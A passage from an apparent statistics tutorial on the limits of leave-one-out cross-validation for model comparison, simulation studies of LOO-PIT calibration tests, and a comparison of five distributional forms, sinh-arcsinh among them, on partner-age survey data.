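A variance is quadratic in the data, so an unbiased estimator has to be a weighted sum of squares $d_i^2$ and products $d_i d_j$. Their averages are $V + m^2$ and $C + m^2$. The weights have to be $n$ and $n(n-1)$ to give the right multiples of $V$ and $C$, but they also add an unwanted term $n^2m^2$. Removing it would require knowing $m$, the average difference being estimated.

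The usual formula gives $n(V - C)$ on average, which differs from the true variance by $n^2C$. With 100 observations and a covariance of 0.0001, this difference would be 1. Statisticians have derived an unbiased estimator for some models, and Sivula and colleagues point out that an estimate can be useful without being exactly unbiased.

The other problem is that the formula concerns only how much elpd_diff would vary from sample to sample. The true difference between the two fitted models varies as well, since each sample gives a different fit. The variance of the error is

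$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{estimate}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{truth}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{estimate}, \text{truth}) .$$

In the example with the fixed and the learned mean, the two variances are ½ each and the covariance is −½, which gives a total of 2, while the square of se_diff averages only 1.

### Outliers that neither model can explain

Leave-one-out can also be biased. Suppose 99 observations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a 100th lies at 20, and the model is a normal with unknown mean and standard deviation. Fitted without the outlier, the model gives it a log score of about −81. Fitted to all 100 observations, the model has a standard deviation of about 2.2 and would give a new observation at 20 a log score of about −31. If future samples also contain one such outlier, leave-one-out underestimates this model's total log score by about 50.

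Most, but not all, of this error cancels when both models are normal. In the simulations by Sivula and colleagues, an outlier of this size usually biased elpd_diff, making it too far from zero, too close to zero, or wrong in sign, depending on the setting. Their theory for regressions with a known noise level shows that the bias can grow with the square of the outlier's size, in proportion to it, or not at all. With 512 observations and a useless predictor, the outlier happened to improve the calibration, which they attribute to the particular size they chose. They advise checking the models, and improving them if necessary, before comparing their scores.

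Outliers are less worrying when one of the two models can explain them. Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, compared a normal model with a Student-t model on reaction times containing outliers. They expected the outliers to inflate se_diff, which would make the Student-t even more likely to be the better model than the calculation implied.

### Few observations

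A small sample may contain none of the rare observations that distinguish two forecasts. In the earlier example with 1 percent wild draws, a standard normal forecast scores 0.43 per observation worse than the true distribution on average. But a sample of 50 has a 61 percent chance of containing no wild draw, and the normal then leads the true distribution by about 0.4 in total, usually with a standard error of a few hundredths. A forecaster who looked only at the ratio of the difference to its standard error would conclude that the worse forecast was clearly better.

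Sivula and colleagues treat a sample of fewer than about 100 observations as small. Even 100 may be too few when the models differ little or are slightly misspecified.

### Why flexible forms meet this problem so often

Comparisons of distributional forms often pit a flexible form against a normal that it contains. The sinh-arcsinh distribution, for example, has one parameter for skewness and one for tail weight. Apart from location and scale, it describes a variable $X$ for which

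$$\sinh(\delta\,\mathrm{arsinh}\,X - \epsilon)$$

is standard normal. At $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the two functions undo each other and $X$ itself is normal. The Student-t becomes normal as its degrees of freedom go to infinity.

If the data are nearly normal, the fitted sinh-arcsinh ends up close to $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, and the fitted Student-t has many degrees of freedom. Either model then predicts almost the same as the normal, and in that situation se_diff is too small and the errors are skewed. With exactly normal data and a large sample, the argument for one extra parameter extends to the sinh-arcsinh's two. The normal's true lead in expected log predictive density averages 1, but leave-one-out favors the sinh-arcsinh in 13.5 percent of samples, and this rate does not fall as the number of observations grows.

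The same difficulty arises when the normal distribution is slightly wrong. If the data come from a Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom, the best-fitting normal loses only about 0.0009 per observation, so the total loss would take roughly 4,500 observations to reach 4. With fewer observations, a comparison is unlikely to separate the two distributions reliably, and the choice between them will rarely affect predictions except far out in the tails.

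### Reading a difference

Vehtari and Bockting suggest reading three numbers: elpd_diff for the size of the difference, se_diff for the uncertainty around it, and p_worse for the probability that the lower-scoring model really predicts worse. The last comes from the normal approximation. Because the loo package gives the lower-scoring model a negative elpd_diff,

$$\text{p\_worse} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\text{elpd\_diff}}{\text{se\_diff}}\right).$$

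An elpd_diff of −10 with a se_diff of 4 gives a p_worse of $\Phi(2.5) = 0.994$. p_worse is never below 0.5 because the package ranks the models by score first. If se_diff is too small, p_worse is too close to 1.

The loo manual by Vehtari and colleagues describes two warnings that the package prints beside a comparison. One appears when there are fewer than 100 observations, and the manual suggests doubling se_diff for a more cautious estimate. The other appears when elpd_diff is between −4 and 4, which according to the manual usually supports treating the models as predictively similar. If both conditions hold, the package prints only the sample-size warning. A separate warning counts the observations with a high Pareto $k$. None of these warnings detects outliers directly, so the forecaster still has to check the predictions against the data.

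The limit of 4 is a rule of thumb. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) connects it to model averaging. If each model's weight is proportional to the exponential of its elpd_loo, a difference of 4 gives the weaker model a weight of 1.8 percent. In the example with the fixed and the learned mean, the needlessly flexible model leads by more than 4 in about one sample in 640.

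Many people instead count any difference larger than two standard errors as real, which amounts to requiring a p_worse of about 0.977. In the example, this rule almost never picks the flexible model by mistake. But in 35 percent of samples it declares the fixed model a clear winner, even though that model's true lead in every one of those samples is at most 0.1 and the forecasts are practically the same.

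The next table applies the software's rules to some invented results.

| elpd_diff | se_diff | Observations | p_worse | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3 | 500 | 0.9996 | The models predict about equally well |
| −10 | 4 | 60 | 0.994 | Doubling se_diff gives 0.894, so more data would help |
| −10 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.994 | The lower-scoring model is very probably worse |
| −30 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.933 | A few observations may be driving the difference |

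Doubling se_diff means that a difference has to be four times the original standard error to reach a p_worse of 0.977. Doubling is crude because it widens the normal curve without making it skewed. In one of Vehtari and Bockting's comparisons, on 17 observations, doubling lowered p_worse from 0.95 to 0.80.

When the difference is below 4, McLatchie and Vehtari suggest averaging the models if neither contains the other, choosing the more complex one after checking that its priors are sensible, or keeping both. If one form contains the other, the posterior of the extra parameter may be more informative than the scores. For a sinh-arcsinh, the forecaster would check whether $\epsilon$ is clearly different from 0 and $\delta$ from 1.

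### Choosing the best of many

Among many candidate models, the one with the highest elpd_loo tends to be a good model whose estimate is also too high by chance. McLatchie and Vehtari define the selection-induced bias as that model's elpd_loo minus its true ELPD.

In their simulation, 100 observations depended on at most one of many predictors. They compared a model without predictors to models that each used one, and picked the model with the highest elpd_loo. With two candidates, the bias was negligible. With 100, it made the choice unsafe unless the real predictor's coefficient was at least about 0.3, with the outcome's overall standard deviation fixed at 1. However, the chosen model predicted almost as well as the best candidate, so the danger in this simulation was mostly overconfidence in the chosen model.

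Their correction starts from the question of how large the best of $K$ differences would be by luck alone. If none of the models is better than a baseline, and the estimated differences from it are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma_K$, the largest is on average about

$$\sigma_K\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{2K}\right).$$

The multiplier is 0.67 for 2 models, 1.64 for 10 and 2.58 for 100. Five distributional forms with six sets of predictors give 30 models and a multiplier of 2.13, so if $\sigma_K$ is 2, a best lead of up to about 4.3 over the baseline could easily be due to chance. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate $\sigma_K$ from the upper half of the observed differences, because chance differences tend to be skewed. Over 100 repetitions with no useful predictor, the formula closely matched the average best difference.

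This multiple estimates how far luck alone would raise the winner's apparent lead. It understates the bias because the winner is often worse than the baseline, as with the flexible model with a large $z$. For searches that add one predictor at a time, McLatchie and Vehtari therefore subtract 1.5 times the multiple from a step's gain whenever that gain is smaller than the multiple. They took the 1.5 from a negative correlation reported for a single example, and also tried 1 and 2.

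They tested this on simulated data with 100 predictors, of which 15 mattered. The corrected scores stopped rising at about the point where adding predictors stopped improving predictions on new data. With 100 observations, the correction was somewhat too small, while with more than 400 there was little bias to correct. On four real data sets, stopping at the highest corrected score gave better predictions than stopping at the highest elpd_loo. Stopping there also did better than taking the smallest model within two standard errors of the best, a rule that chose models that were too small.

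The correction needs no further model fits. Cross-validating or bootstrapping the whole selection procedure, the older alternatives, takes far more computation, but McLatchie and Vehtari recommend these methods if the differences have too heavy a tail for the normal approximation. The loo package makes a related check when comparing more than 11 models. It recomputes the differences from the median model and prints a warning if the best model's lead could be due to chance. The manual then recommends averaging the models, for example by stacking, which finds the mixture of forecasts with the highest leave-one-out score. It also suggests projection, which builds smaller models that approximate the predictions of one large, trusted model.

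### Can leave-one-out confirm a simple model?

In the example with the fixed and the learned mean, the fixed model's estimated lead is $1 - z^2/2$, so it is never much above 1, even with unlimited data. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) object to this in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. When the data agree perfectly with a simple model, such as when the sample average is exactly 0, the lead approaches 1 as the sample grows, giving the simple model a weight of 0.731. The limit is the same for coin flips that are exactly half heads.

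Their oldest example is induction. One model holds that all ravens are black, and the other gives the proportion of black ravens a beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $n - 1$ black ravens, the second model gives the next one a probability of $(a+n-1)/(a+b+n-1)$ of being black, so its total log score is

$$n\log\frac{a+n-1}{a+b+n-1} \;\to\; -b .$$

The shortfall per raven shrinks as fast as the number of ravens grows. With a uniform prior, $b$ is 1 and the weight of the general law never exceeds 0.731. With $a = b = \tfrac12$, a single black raven gives the law a weight of 0.667, and further black ravens lower it towards 0.622. Gronau and Wagenmakers regard it as common sense that confirming evidence should increase support without limit.

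A Bayes factor does behave this way. Under a uniform prior, the probability of $n$ black ravens in a row is $1/(n+1)$, so 1,000 of them favor the law by 1,001 to 1. The Bayes factor includes the flexible model's heavy losses on the early observations. Leave-one-out omits those losses, which helps only the flexible model because the simple one has no parameters to estimate.

Defenders of leave-one-out can reply that prediction is a different aim. Once the flexible model has learned that nearly all ravens are black, its forecasts for the next raven are almost as good as the law's. In the example with the normal mean, the fixed model's true lead averages only ½ at any sample size, so an estimate of predictive performance should not show a lead that keeps growing. The Bayes factor also depends heavily on the prior. With 100 observations averaging exactly 0, it favors the fixed model by 10 to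 1 under a standard normal prior on the mean and by 100 to 1 under a prior ten times as wide, although the two priors lead to almost identical forecasts.

Gronau and Wagenmakers anticipate the objection that simple models are never exactly true in real applications. They answer that users should still remember that leave-one-out compares models already fitted to almost all the data. After three published commentaries, they still concluded in *Rejoinder* (2019) that methods based on leave-one-out do not suit the goals of mathematical psychology. Researchers who expect every candidate model to be wrong have reached the opposite view. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a study of models of evolutionary history, found Bayes factors inadequate for choosing the closest approximation and leave-one-out the best of the cross-validation methods.

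The dispute depends on whether the simple model could be exactly true. A law about ravens could be, and a coin could be exactly fair, so someone testing either has good reason to want support that grows without limit with more data. Hardly anyone believes that journey times are exactly normal. For a forecaster choosing among distributional forms, a small elpd_diff means the simpler form predicts about as well as the flexible one, but it is not evidence that the simpler form is true.

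## Simulation studies of calibration checks

The forecast with the higher elpd_loo can still be badly calibrated, so the forecaster has to check calibration separately. Any calibration check will sometimes flag a well-calibrated forecast or miss a badly calibrated one. Researchers can measure how often each error happens by simulating data from a known distribution.

### Checking a forecast on its own data

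The 20 commuters in the earlier example each logged five journeys, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes around each person's own average. This time the forecaster estimates each average from that person's five journeys alone. Each journey shifts the average used to forecast it towards itself, so its distance from that average has a variance of 20, while the forecast, which allows for uncertainty about the average, has a variance of 30. As a result, the PIT values cluster around one half and the 90 percent intervals contain 95.6 percent of the journeys, even though the model is correct.

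This clustering can also hide miscalibration. A forecaster who wrongly took the standard deviation to be 4.08 minutes would issue forecasts with a variance of 20, and the PIT values on the fitting data would look uniform. But the 90 percent intervals would contain only 82 percent of journeys left out of the fit.

Leaving the journey out removes the pull. The forecast then comes from the person's other four journeys, and both the miss and the forecast have a variance of 31.25 under the correct model, so each LOO-PIT value is exactly uniform. Tesso and Vehtari derive an approximation for models in general. If the model contains the true process, then apart from a small term for the width of the posterior,

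$$u_i \approx F_i(\theta_0) + f_i \cdot (\hat\theta - \theta_0) - \frac{c_i}{n-1} .$$

$F_i(\theta_0)$ is the PIT under the true parameters, $\hat\theta$ is the estimate from all the data, and $f_i$ is the rate at which the PIT changes with the parameters. The last term corrects for the observation's influence on its own forecast, which PIT values computed on the fitting data do not do.

### Why LOO-PIT values depend on one another

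The estimation error $\hat\theta - \theta_0$ in this formula is the same for all $n$ observations, which makes their LOO-PIT values dependent. In the earlier example with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the leave-one-out misses were −3.75, −2.50, −1.25, 0 and 7.50, which sum to zero. The misses always sum to zero in that model because each is 5/4 times the value's distance from the overall average, so if four values fall below their forecasts, the fifth must fall above.

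LOO-PIT values are spread more evenly than independent draws would be. With 100 observations and one estimated mean, the number of LOO-PIT values below one half has a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 5 for independent values. A test that assumes independence therefore overestimates the random variation and rejects too rarely.

Tesso and Vehtari prove that the covariance between any two LOO-PIT values shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and that the dependence is confined to at most as many directions as the model has parameters. They measure model complexity by the effective number of parameters, which is the log score on the data used to fit the model minus elpd_loo. Dependence is strong when the ratio of this number to the sample size is large, as in a model with a separate average for every few observations. They conclude that the dependence becomes negligible as this ratio approaches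 zero.

The dependence between any two values becomes negligible in very large samples, but dependence can still affect a test of the whole set. Each covariance shrinks like $1/n$ while the number of pairs grows like $n^2$, so the sum of the covariances grows like $n$, as fast as the sum of the variances. In the example with one estimated mean, the standard deviation of the count below one half stays at about 60 percent of what it would be if the values were independent, however large the sample.

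### Bands around the whole curve

The usual plot of PIT values shows their empirical cumulative distribution function, which is the fraction of values no larger than $z$ for each $z$ between 0 and 1. For a calibrated forecast, this curve stays near the diagonal. If the PIT values are also independent, the number at or below $z$ follows a binomial distribution, which gives an interval for the curve at each $z$. But a curve that has a 95 percent chance of lying inside the interval at each point has a much lower chance of lying inside all of them.

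*Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) constructs bands that contain the whole curve of a uniform sample 95 percent of the time. The simulation method draws many uniform samples and records the smallest two-sided p-value along each one's curve. The 5th percentile of these minimum p-values replaces 0.05 as the level for the interval at each point. A faster method computes, point by point, the probability that a uniform sample stays inside the band. For 250 observations, it took 0.6 seconds instead of 10.

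The simulations tested the bands on 100,000 samples of 100 independent values for each of many departures from uniformity. The bands generally performed about as well as the tests recommended for each kind of departure. They were weaker when the values clustered around one half, which happens when a forecast is too wide.

The older Kolmogorov-Smirnov band has the same width everywhere on the PIT scale. The test uses only the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal, and it is insensitive in the tails. Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021), in *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, instead test every sorted observation at the same level. They simulated 100 regression errors from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and compared them with a normal distribution. Points in both tails fell outside their band, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band contained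 every point.

All these bands assume a forecast fixed in advance. Weine and colleagues tested their 5 percent band on forecasts fitted to the data by drawing 10,000 normal samples and estimating the mean and standard deviation from each. The false alarm rate was 0.11 percent for samples of size 100 and 1.1 percent for samples of size 10,000. With the true mean and standard deviation, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8 percent. Estimating with the median and a robust measure of spread brought the rate back to between 4 and 5 percent, but using the median absolute deviation, another common robust measure of spread, raised it to about 10 percent.

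Säilynoja and colleagues warned that using their bands for LOO-PIT needed further research. Their example was a normal model with unknown mean and standard deviation, whose predictive distribution is a Student-t that approaches the normal only in large samples. But with the usual flat priors, each LOO-PIT value in this example is exactly uniform over repeated samples, so the more serious problem is dependence among the values.

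### Three tests that allow for dependence

Tesso and Vehtari avoid modeling the joint distribution of the LOO-PIT values. Their tests compute one p-value for each observation or point on the curve and then combine them by a method that tolerates dependence. The three tests differ in how they get the separate p-values:

- **POT-C** sorts the values. The $i$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform values follows a beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $n+1-i$, and the p-value measures how far into either tail of that distribution the observed value lies.
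- **PRIT-C** works with ranks. It counts the values at or below each point $z$ and compares the count with a binomial distribution.
- **PIET-C** converts each value to a quantile of some continuous distribution and finds how extreme that quantile is. The choice of distribution cancels out, so the p-value is just $2\min(u_i, 1-u_i)$. It is small only when the observation lies far out in its own forecast.

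The Cauchy method turns each p-value $p_i$ into $\tan((0.5 - p_i)\pi)$, which follows a standard Cauchy distribution if $p_i$ is uniform, and averages the results:

$$T = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \tan\big((0.5 - p_i)\pi\big), \qquad p^* = \frac12 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi} .$$

The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that an average of independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single one. An average of identical copies does too. The tail of $T$ is therefore nearly the same under weak and strong dependence, so the combined p-value $p^*$ is reliable when it is small. If one of 100 p-values is 0.001 and the rest are 0.5, $p^*$ is about 0.10, and it falls to 0.01 if ten of them are 0.001.

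### False alarms

To count false alarms, Tesso and Vehtari simulated data from 50 groups, with a wavy effect of one predictor and normal noise. The fitted model had an average for each group and a spline, a smooth curve built from $k$ simple pieces. It described the true process well, so a test at the 5 percent level should have rejected about 5 percent of the time. They varied $k$ and the number of observations per group, and simulated 5,000 data sets for each setting. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each test rejected.

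| Spline pieces | Observations per group | POT-C | PIET-C | PRIT-C | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 24 | 10 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 10 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 15 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

PIET-C's rejection rate stays close to 5 percent throughout. POT-C and PRIT-C reject too seldom when the model is complex for its data, because their beta and binomial distributions still assume independence. The Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, also rejects too seldom in these cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test almost never rejects, even with 750 observations, as one would expect if dependence still affects the middle of the curve. POT-C can also reject too often. In the last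 row it rejects 6.8 percent of the time, which is too far above 5 percent to be chance in 5,000 trials.

Two competing methods compute PIT values from parameter values drawn from the full posterior. The sampled posterior p-value uses a single draw and had a false alarm rate of 4.4 to 6.0 percent. Uniform parametrization checks repeat the test for many draws and combine the p-values with the Cauchy method. Their false alarm rate was too high in every setting, ranging from 6.3 to 10.7 percent.

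### Power, and a blind spot

To measure power, Tesso and Vehtari fitted a normal model with 50 group averages to non-normal data with only five observations per group. The data came from Student-t distributions with various degrees of freedom, skewed lognormal distributions, and symmetric distributions with lighter tails than the normal, again with 5,000 data sets per setting. PIET-C was by far the most powerful test on heavy-tailed data, and the new tests also had an advantage on skewed data. POT-C and PIET-C both detected these departures far more often than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests applied to the same LOO-PIT values.

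Every method did badly on light-tailed data, and the power of the new tests fell to zero. PIET-C failed because a forecast with too-heavy tails produces few PIT values near 0 or 1, so its formula gives few small p-values. The bands of Säilynoja and colleagues are also weakest when PIT values cluster in the middle. A forecaster who replaces a normal with a Student-t may therefore pass these checks with tails that are far too heavy, and should also look at the log score, which penalizes probability placed on values that do not occur.

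They also fitted binomial and Poisson models to counts that varied more than those models allow. The new tests again generally did better than the other checks, although PIET-C only matched uniform parametrization checks in the binomial case. In further simulations modeled on a trial of a cannabis-dependence treatment, random variation in the outcomes mattered more than uncertainty about the parameters. There PIET-C did worse than uniform parametrization checks and often worse than the single-draw check, while POT-C still did slightly better than both.

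Tesso and Vehtari argue that the simultaneous bands are too wide for LOO-PIT, and they show an example of 200 dependent values in which the curve stays inside the band but POT-C rejects. They did not include the bands in their power simulations, so the simulations don't measure how much the new tests gain over them. One example is not enough to tell how often the methods would disagree or which would be right. They recommend POT-C by default and PIET-C for a suspected problem in the tails.

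### Reading the plot

The curve also shows what kind of fault a forecast has.

If the forecasts are too wide, the curve starts below the diagonal, climbs steeply through the center and ends above it, forming an S shape. If the forecasts are too narrow, the curve rises quickly at both ends and is flatter in the middle. The QQ plot of PIT values described earlier has its axes swapped, so an S shape in that plot means the forecasts are too narrow.

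If outcomes tend to exceed the forecasts, the curve falls below the diagonal. In one example from Säilynoja and colleagues, 250 outcomes came from a normal distribution with mean 0.25, and the forecast was a standard normal. The expected fraction of PIT values below one half is 0.40, about three standard errors below one half. With many observations, the band lies so close to the diagonal that such gaps are hard to see, so Säilynoja and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between the curve and the diagonal.

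Outliers appear as departures at the two ends of the curve and can be nearly invisible. In a year of 250 journeys, the 100-minute journey moves the curve by only 0.004, even though its PIT under the normal commuting forecast is a trillionth below 1. POT-C compares that PIT with the beta distribution for the largest of 250 values and gives a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. Tesso and Vehtari therefore color the points that contribute most to the combined statistic $T$, so that even a tiny departure stands out. They advise computing PIT values from the model's cumulative distribution function. A PIT estimated by counting simulated outcomes may be exactly 0 or 1, which POT-C and PIET-C cannot handle.

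Too many PIT values near 0 and 1 can have more than one cause. Nguyen, Bonici and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method to astronomy in *LOO-PIT*, point out that fitting a straight line to curved data can produce this pattern when the stated uncertainty is right. They also warn that in some problems even the correct model does not give uniform LOO-PIT values. They therefore simulate data from the correct model, compute the LOO-PIT values, and use that distribution as the baseline instead of the diagonal.

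### How well QQ plots reveal the wrong form

Säilynoja and colleagues adapted their bands from an earlier method for normal QQ plots. Aldor-Noiman, Brown and colleagues (2013) called their version "tail-sensitive" in *The Power to See* and measured how often it detected non-normal data. The table gives the percentage of samples of 100 observations that each test rejected at the 5 percent level when the mean and standard deviation were known.

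| True distribution | Tail-sensitive band | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 50 | 14 | 19 |
| Laplace | 49 | 24 | 23 |
| Logistic | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| Chi-squared, 5 degrees of freedom | 95 | 35 | 50 |
| Chi-squared, 100 degrees of freedom | 9 | 6 | 7 |

The tail-sensitive band is the best of the three in every row, but it fails to detect a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom half the time. Skewness is easy to detect in the chi-squared distribution where it is 1.26 and nearly impossible to detect in the one where it is 0.28. The commuting gamma lies between them at 0.67. When 0.1 percent of the data came from a normal distribution ten times as wide, the band rejected 11 percent of samples. No test could have done much better, because only about one sample in ten contained any such observation.

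When the mean and standard deviation are unknown, Aldor-Noiman and colleagues estimated both from each simulated sample before constructing the band. Power against the Student-t then rose to 70 percent, close to the 71 percent of the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard normality test that has no plot. Presumably power rose because the fitted line follows the data, which leaves less random variation for the band to allow for.

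It is harder to test how well people read the plots without a band, because someone who sees only one plot can't tell how much random variation to expect. The line-up protocol solves this by hiding the real plot among 19 plots of data simulated from the model and asking viewers to pick the most different one. A viewer who guesses has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot. If three of five viewers pick it independently, the probability that they were all guessing correctly by luck is about one in 860. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023), a study of residual plots, cites an earlier validation in which people reading line-ups performed similarly to conventional tests. In an experiment with normal QQ plots, line-ups were more powerful than traditional tests of normality, and they worked better with ordinary plots than with plots of the difference from the diagonal. This is some evidence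 against the difference plots recommended for large samples, at least when they have no band.

### Reference values for a QQ error

A QQ error reported on its own has no diagonal or band to compare it with, so it needs a reference value. For 250 journeys and a correct forecast fixed in advance, the typical error was 0.90 minutes. If journey times are normal with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the forecaster estimates the mean and standard deviation from the same 250 journeys, the typical error falls to 0.54 minutes. An observed error of 0.9 minutes would therefore be typical for the fixed forecast but would suggest a problem with the fitted normal.

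The procedure that Aldor-Noiman and colleagues use for their bands also works for a QQ error. The forecaster simulates many data sets of the same size from the fitted distribution, refits the same distributional form to each, and computes the QQ error of each fit. If the observed error is larger than 95 percent of the simulated ones, the form is probably wrong.

Comparing two forms requires an interval for the difference. The forecaster can draw observations at random with replacement to make a new data set of the same size, compute both QQ errors on it, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. This is the bootstrap. Where people contribute several records each, the forecaster should resample whole people. It helps to compare squared errors. For two fixed forecasts $A$ and $B$, with the sample's deciles $\hat Q_k$ and the forecasts' deciles $A_k$ and $B_k$, the difference in squared QQ error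 is

$$\frac19\sum_{k=1}^{9} (B_k - A_k)(2\hat Q_k - A_k - B_k) .$$

Random error in the sample's deciles biases each QQ error but not the difference, because the squares of the deciles cancel. If a correct fixed forecast has an observed error of 0.90, the bootstrap copies will typically have an error of about 1.27, because resampling adds a second round of sampling error.

If the gamma forecast of commuting times is true, the normal forecast's squared QQ error is expected to be larger by 0.67 square minutes. In samples of 250 journeys, the standard error of this difference is 0.72, so the normal would have the smaller QQ error in about 18 percent of samples. The log score would favor the normal in only about 2 percent. The difference in squared QQ error would reach twice its standard error at about 1,150 journeys, and the difference in log score at about 215.

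The bootstrap does not correct for flexibility. A skew normal fitted to normal data will usually have a smaller QQ error than a fitted normal because its extra parameter lets it fit random variation in the sample, and it will fit the random variation in each bootstrap sample too. To measure how much flexibility alone reduces the QQ error, the forecaster can simulate data sets from the fitted normal, fit both forms to each one and record how much smaller the skew normal's QQ error is. Only a larger reduction on the real data is evidence of skewness.

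## Five distributional forms compared on partner-age surveys

With real data the true distribution is unknown, so a forecaster can judge the candidates only by their scores and calibration checks. Wolock and colleagues computed both elpd_loo and the QQ error for a large set of models of the ages of people's sexual partners, and their tables show how often the two measures agree. Epidemiologists who study HIV need the whole distribution of these ages, because partnerships between people of very different ages lie in the tails and may carry the virus from one generation to the next.

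### Three surveys, 36 subsets, 504 models

The largest survey follows residents of a district in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, and provided 77,619 partnerships from 2004 to 2018. A similar study in Manicaland, Zimbabwe, provided 58,676 from 1998 to 2013, and a national household survey of Haiti in 2016–17 provided 12,447. Respondents gave their own age and sex and the age of each partner from the past year.

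Wolock and colleagues split each survey by sex and into six age groups, from 20–24 to 45–49, and fitted every model separately to each of the 36 subsets. They left out ages 15–19 because those samples were too small for a reliable comparison.

The five forms were the normal, skew normal, gamma, beta and sinh-arcsinh. A gamma distribution always has its longer tail on the right, but men's partners are usually younger than them, so for men the team replaced each partner's age with 150 minus that age. The beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, so they divided ages by 150.

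They also tried four ways of expressing the outcome: the partner's age, the difference between the partner's age and the respondent's, the logarithm of the partner's age, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two ages. They fitted the normal, skew normal and sinh-arcsinh to all four outcomes, but the gamma and beta only to age itself, for a total of 14 models per subset and 504 in all. For each form in each subset, they kept the version with the highest elpd_loo, after using a Jacobian adjustment to convert every density to a density per year of age.

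The article mentions this adjustment only for non-linear transformations, but dividing by 150 also changes the density. Without a correction, the beta's log score would be $\log 150 = 5.0$ higher for every record. Its total for the 170 Haitian men aged 20–24 would be about +368 instead of the −483.5 in the tables, so the team must have corrected for this too.

### The sinh-arcsinh distribution

Jones and Pewsey (2009), in *Sinh-arcsinh distributions*, introduced the family to give a forecaster separate control of skewness and tail weight, with the normal in the middle. It has four parameters: a location $\mu$, a scale $\sigma$, a skewness parameter $\epsilon$ (0 for the normal) and a tail-weight parameter $\delta$ (1 for the normal). With $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, the quantity

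$$S(z) = \sinh(\delta\,\mathrm{arsinh}\,z - \epsilon)$$

is standard normal. The cumulative distribution function is therefore $\Phi(S(z))$, and its slope gives the density

$$f(x) = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\,\frac{\sqrt{1+S(z)^2}}{\sqrt{1+z^2}}\;\phi(S(z)).$$

Solving for $x$ gives the quantile at probability $p$:

$$Q(p) = \mu + \sigma\sinh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{arsinh}\,\Phi^{-1}(p) + \epsilon}{\delta}\right).$$

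A positive $\epsilon$ stretches the right side. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, $\delta = 1$ and a scale of 1, the 90th percentile is 1.53 above the median and the 10th percentile is 1.15 below it. The sign convention varies between sources. Pewsey and Abe (2014) and Pewsey (2026), in *An Overview of SAS Distributions*, subtract $\epsilon$ as above, while Wolock and colleagues add it, so a negative $\epsilon$ in their results means a longer right tail.

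The tails are heavier than the normal's when $\delta$ is below 1 and lighter when it is above 1. Jones and Pewsey show that the density always has a single peak and that every moment is finite. Even heavy tails eventually fall faster than any inverse power of the distance from the center, unlike a Student-t's.

Two distributions can nearly match in the middle and still differ greatly in the tails. For example, a normal with a standard deviation of 5 years and a sinh-arcsinh with the same center, $\epsilon = 0$, $\delta = 0.7$ and a scale of 3.03 years have corresponding deciles that differ by at most 0.25 years. The QQ error between them is 0.2 years. But the 99.9th percentile is 15.5 years above the center for the normal and 21.1 years above it for the sinh-arcsinh. For a partner 30 years from the center, the log density is 9.3 higher under the sinh-arcsinh.

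### Which form predicted best

The sinh-arcsinh distribution had the highest elpd_loo in 35 of the 36 subsets. In 29 of those 35, its lead over the next form was more than twice se_diff. Five of the remaining six were in Haiti, which had by far the fewest records. The counts of 35 and 29 match the subset tables, which are the same in the published article and in the preprint that Wolock and colleagues posted in March 2021.

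The next table gives averages over the 12 subsets of each survey. Each score is a total for a subset, so only differences within a column are meaningful. The QQ errors are in years.

| Form | South Africa: score | QQ error | Haiti: score | QQ error | Zimbabwe: score | QQ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinh-arcsinh | −14,312.5 | 0.36 | −2,839.5 | 0.37 | −12,625.8 | 0.44 |
| Skew normal | −14,505.1 | 0.77 | −2,854.0 | 0.65 | −12,778.5 | 0.85 |
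| Normal | −14,593.7 | 0.82 | −2,868.4 | 0.68 | −12,856.8 | 0.97 |
| Beta | −14,748.0 | 0.99 | −2,896.5 | 0.82 | −13,003.5 | 1.11 |
| Gamma | −14,847.2 | 0.83 | −2,917.9 | 0.82 | −13,152.8 | 0.95 |

In every survey, the distribution with the best average score also has the smallest average QQ error, by a wide margin. The two rankings differ lower down. The gamma has the worst average score in all three surveys, but its QQ error is smaller than the beta's in two of them, and in Zimbabwe it is slightly smaller than the normal's as well.

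The sinh-arcsinh is the only one of the five distributions with a parameter for tail weight. The comparison did not include a Student-t or skewed Student-t. The results are therefore good evidence that partner ages have heavier tails than a normal distribution, but they cannot show that the sinh-arcsinh describes those tails better than another heavy-tailed distribution would.

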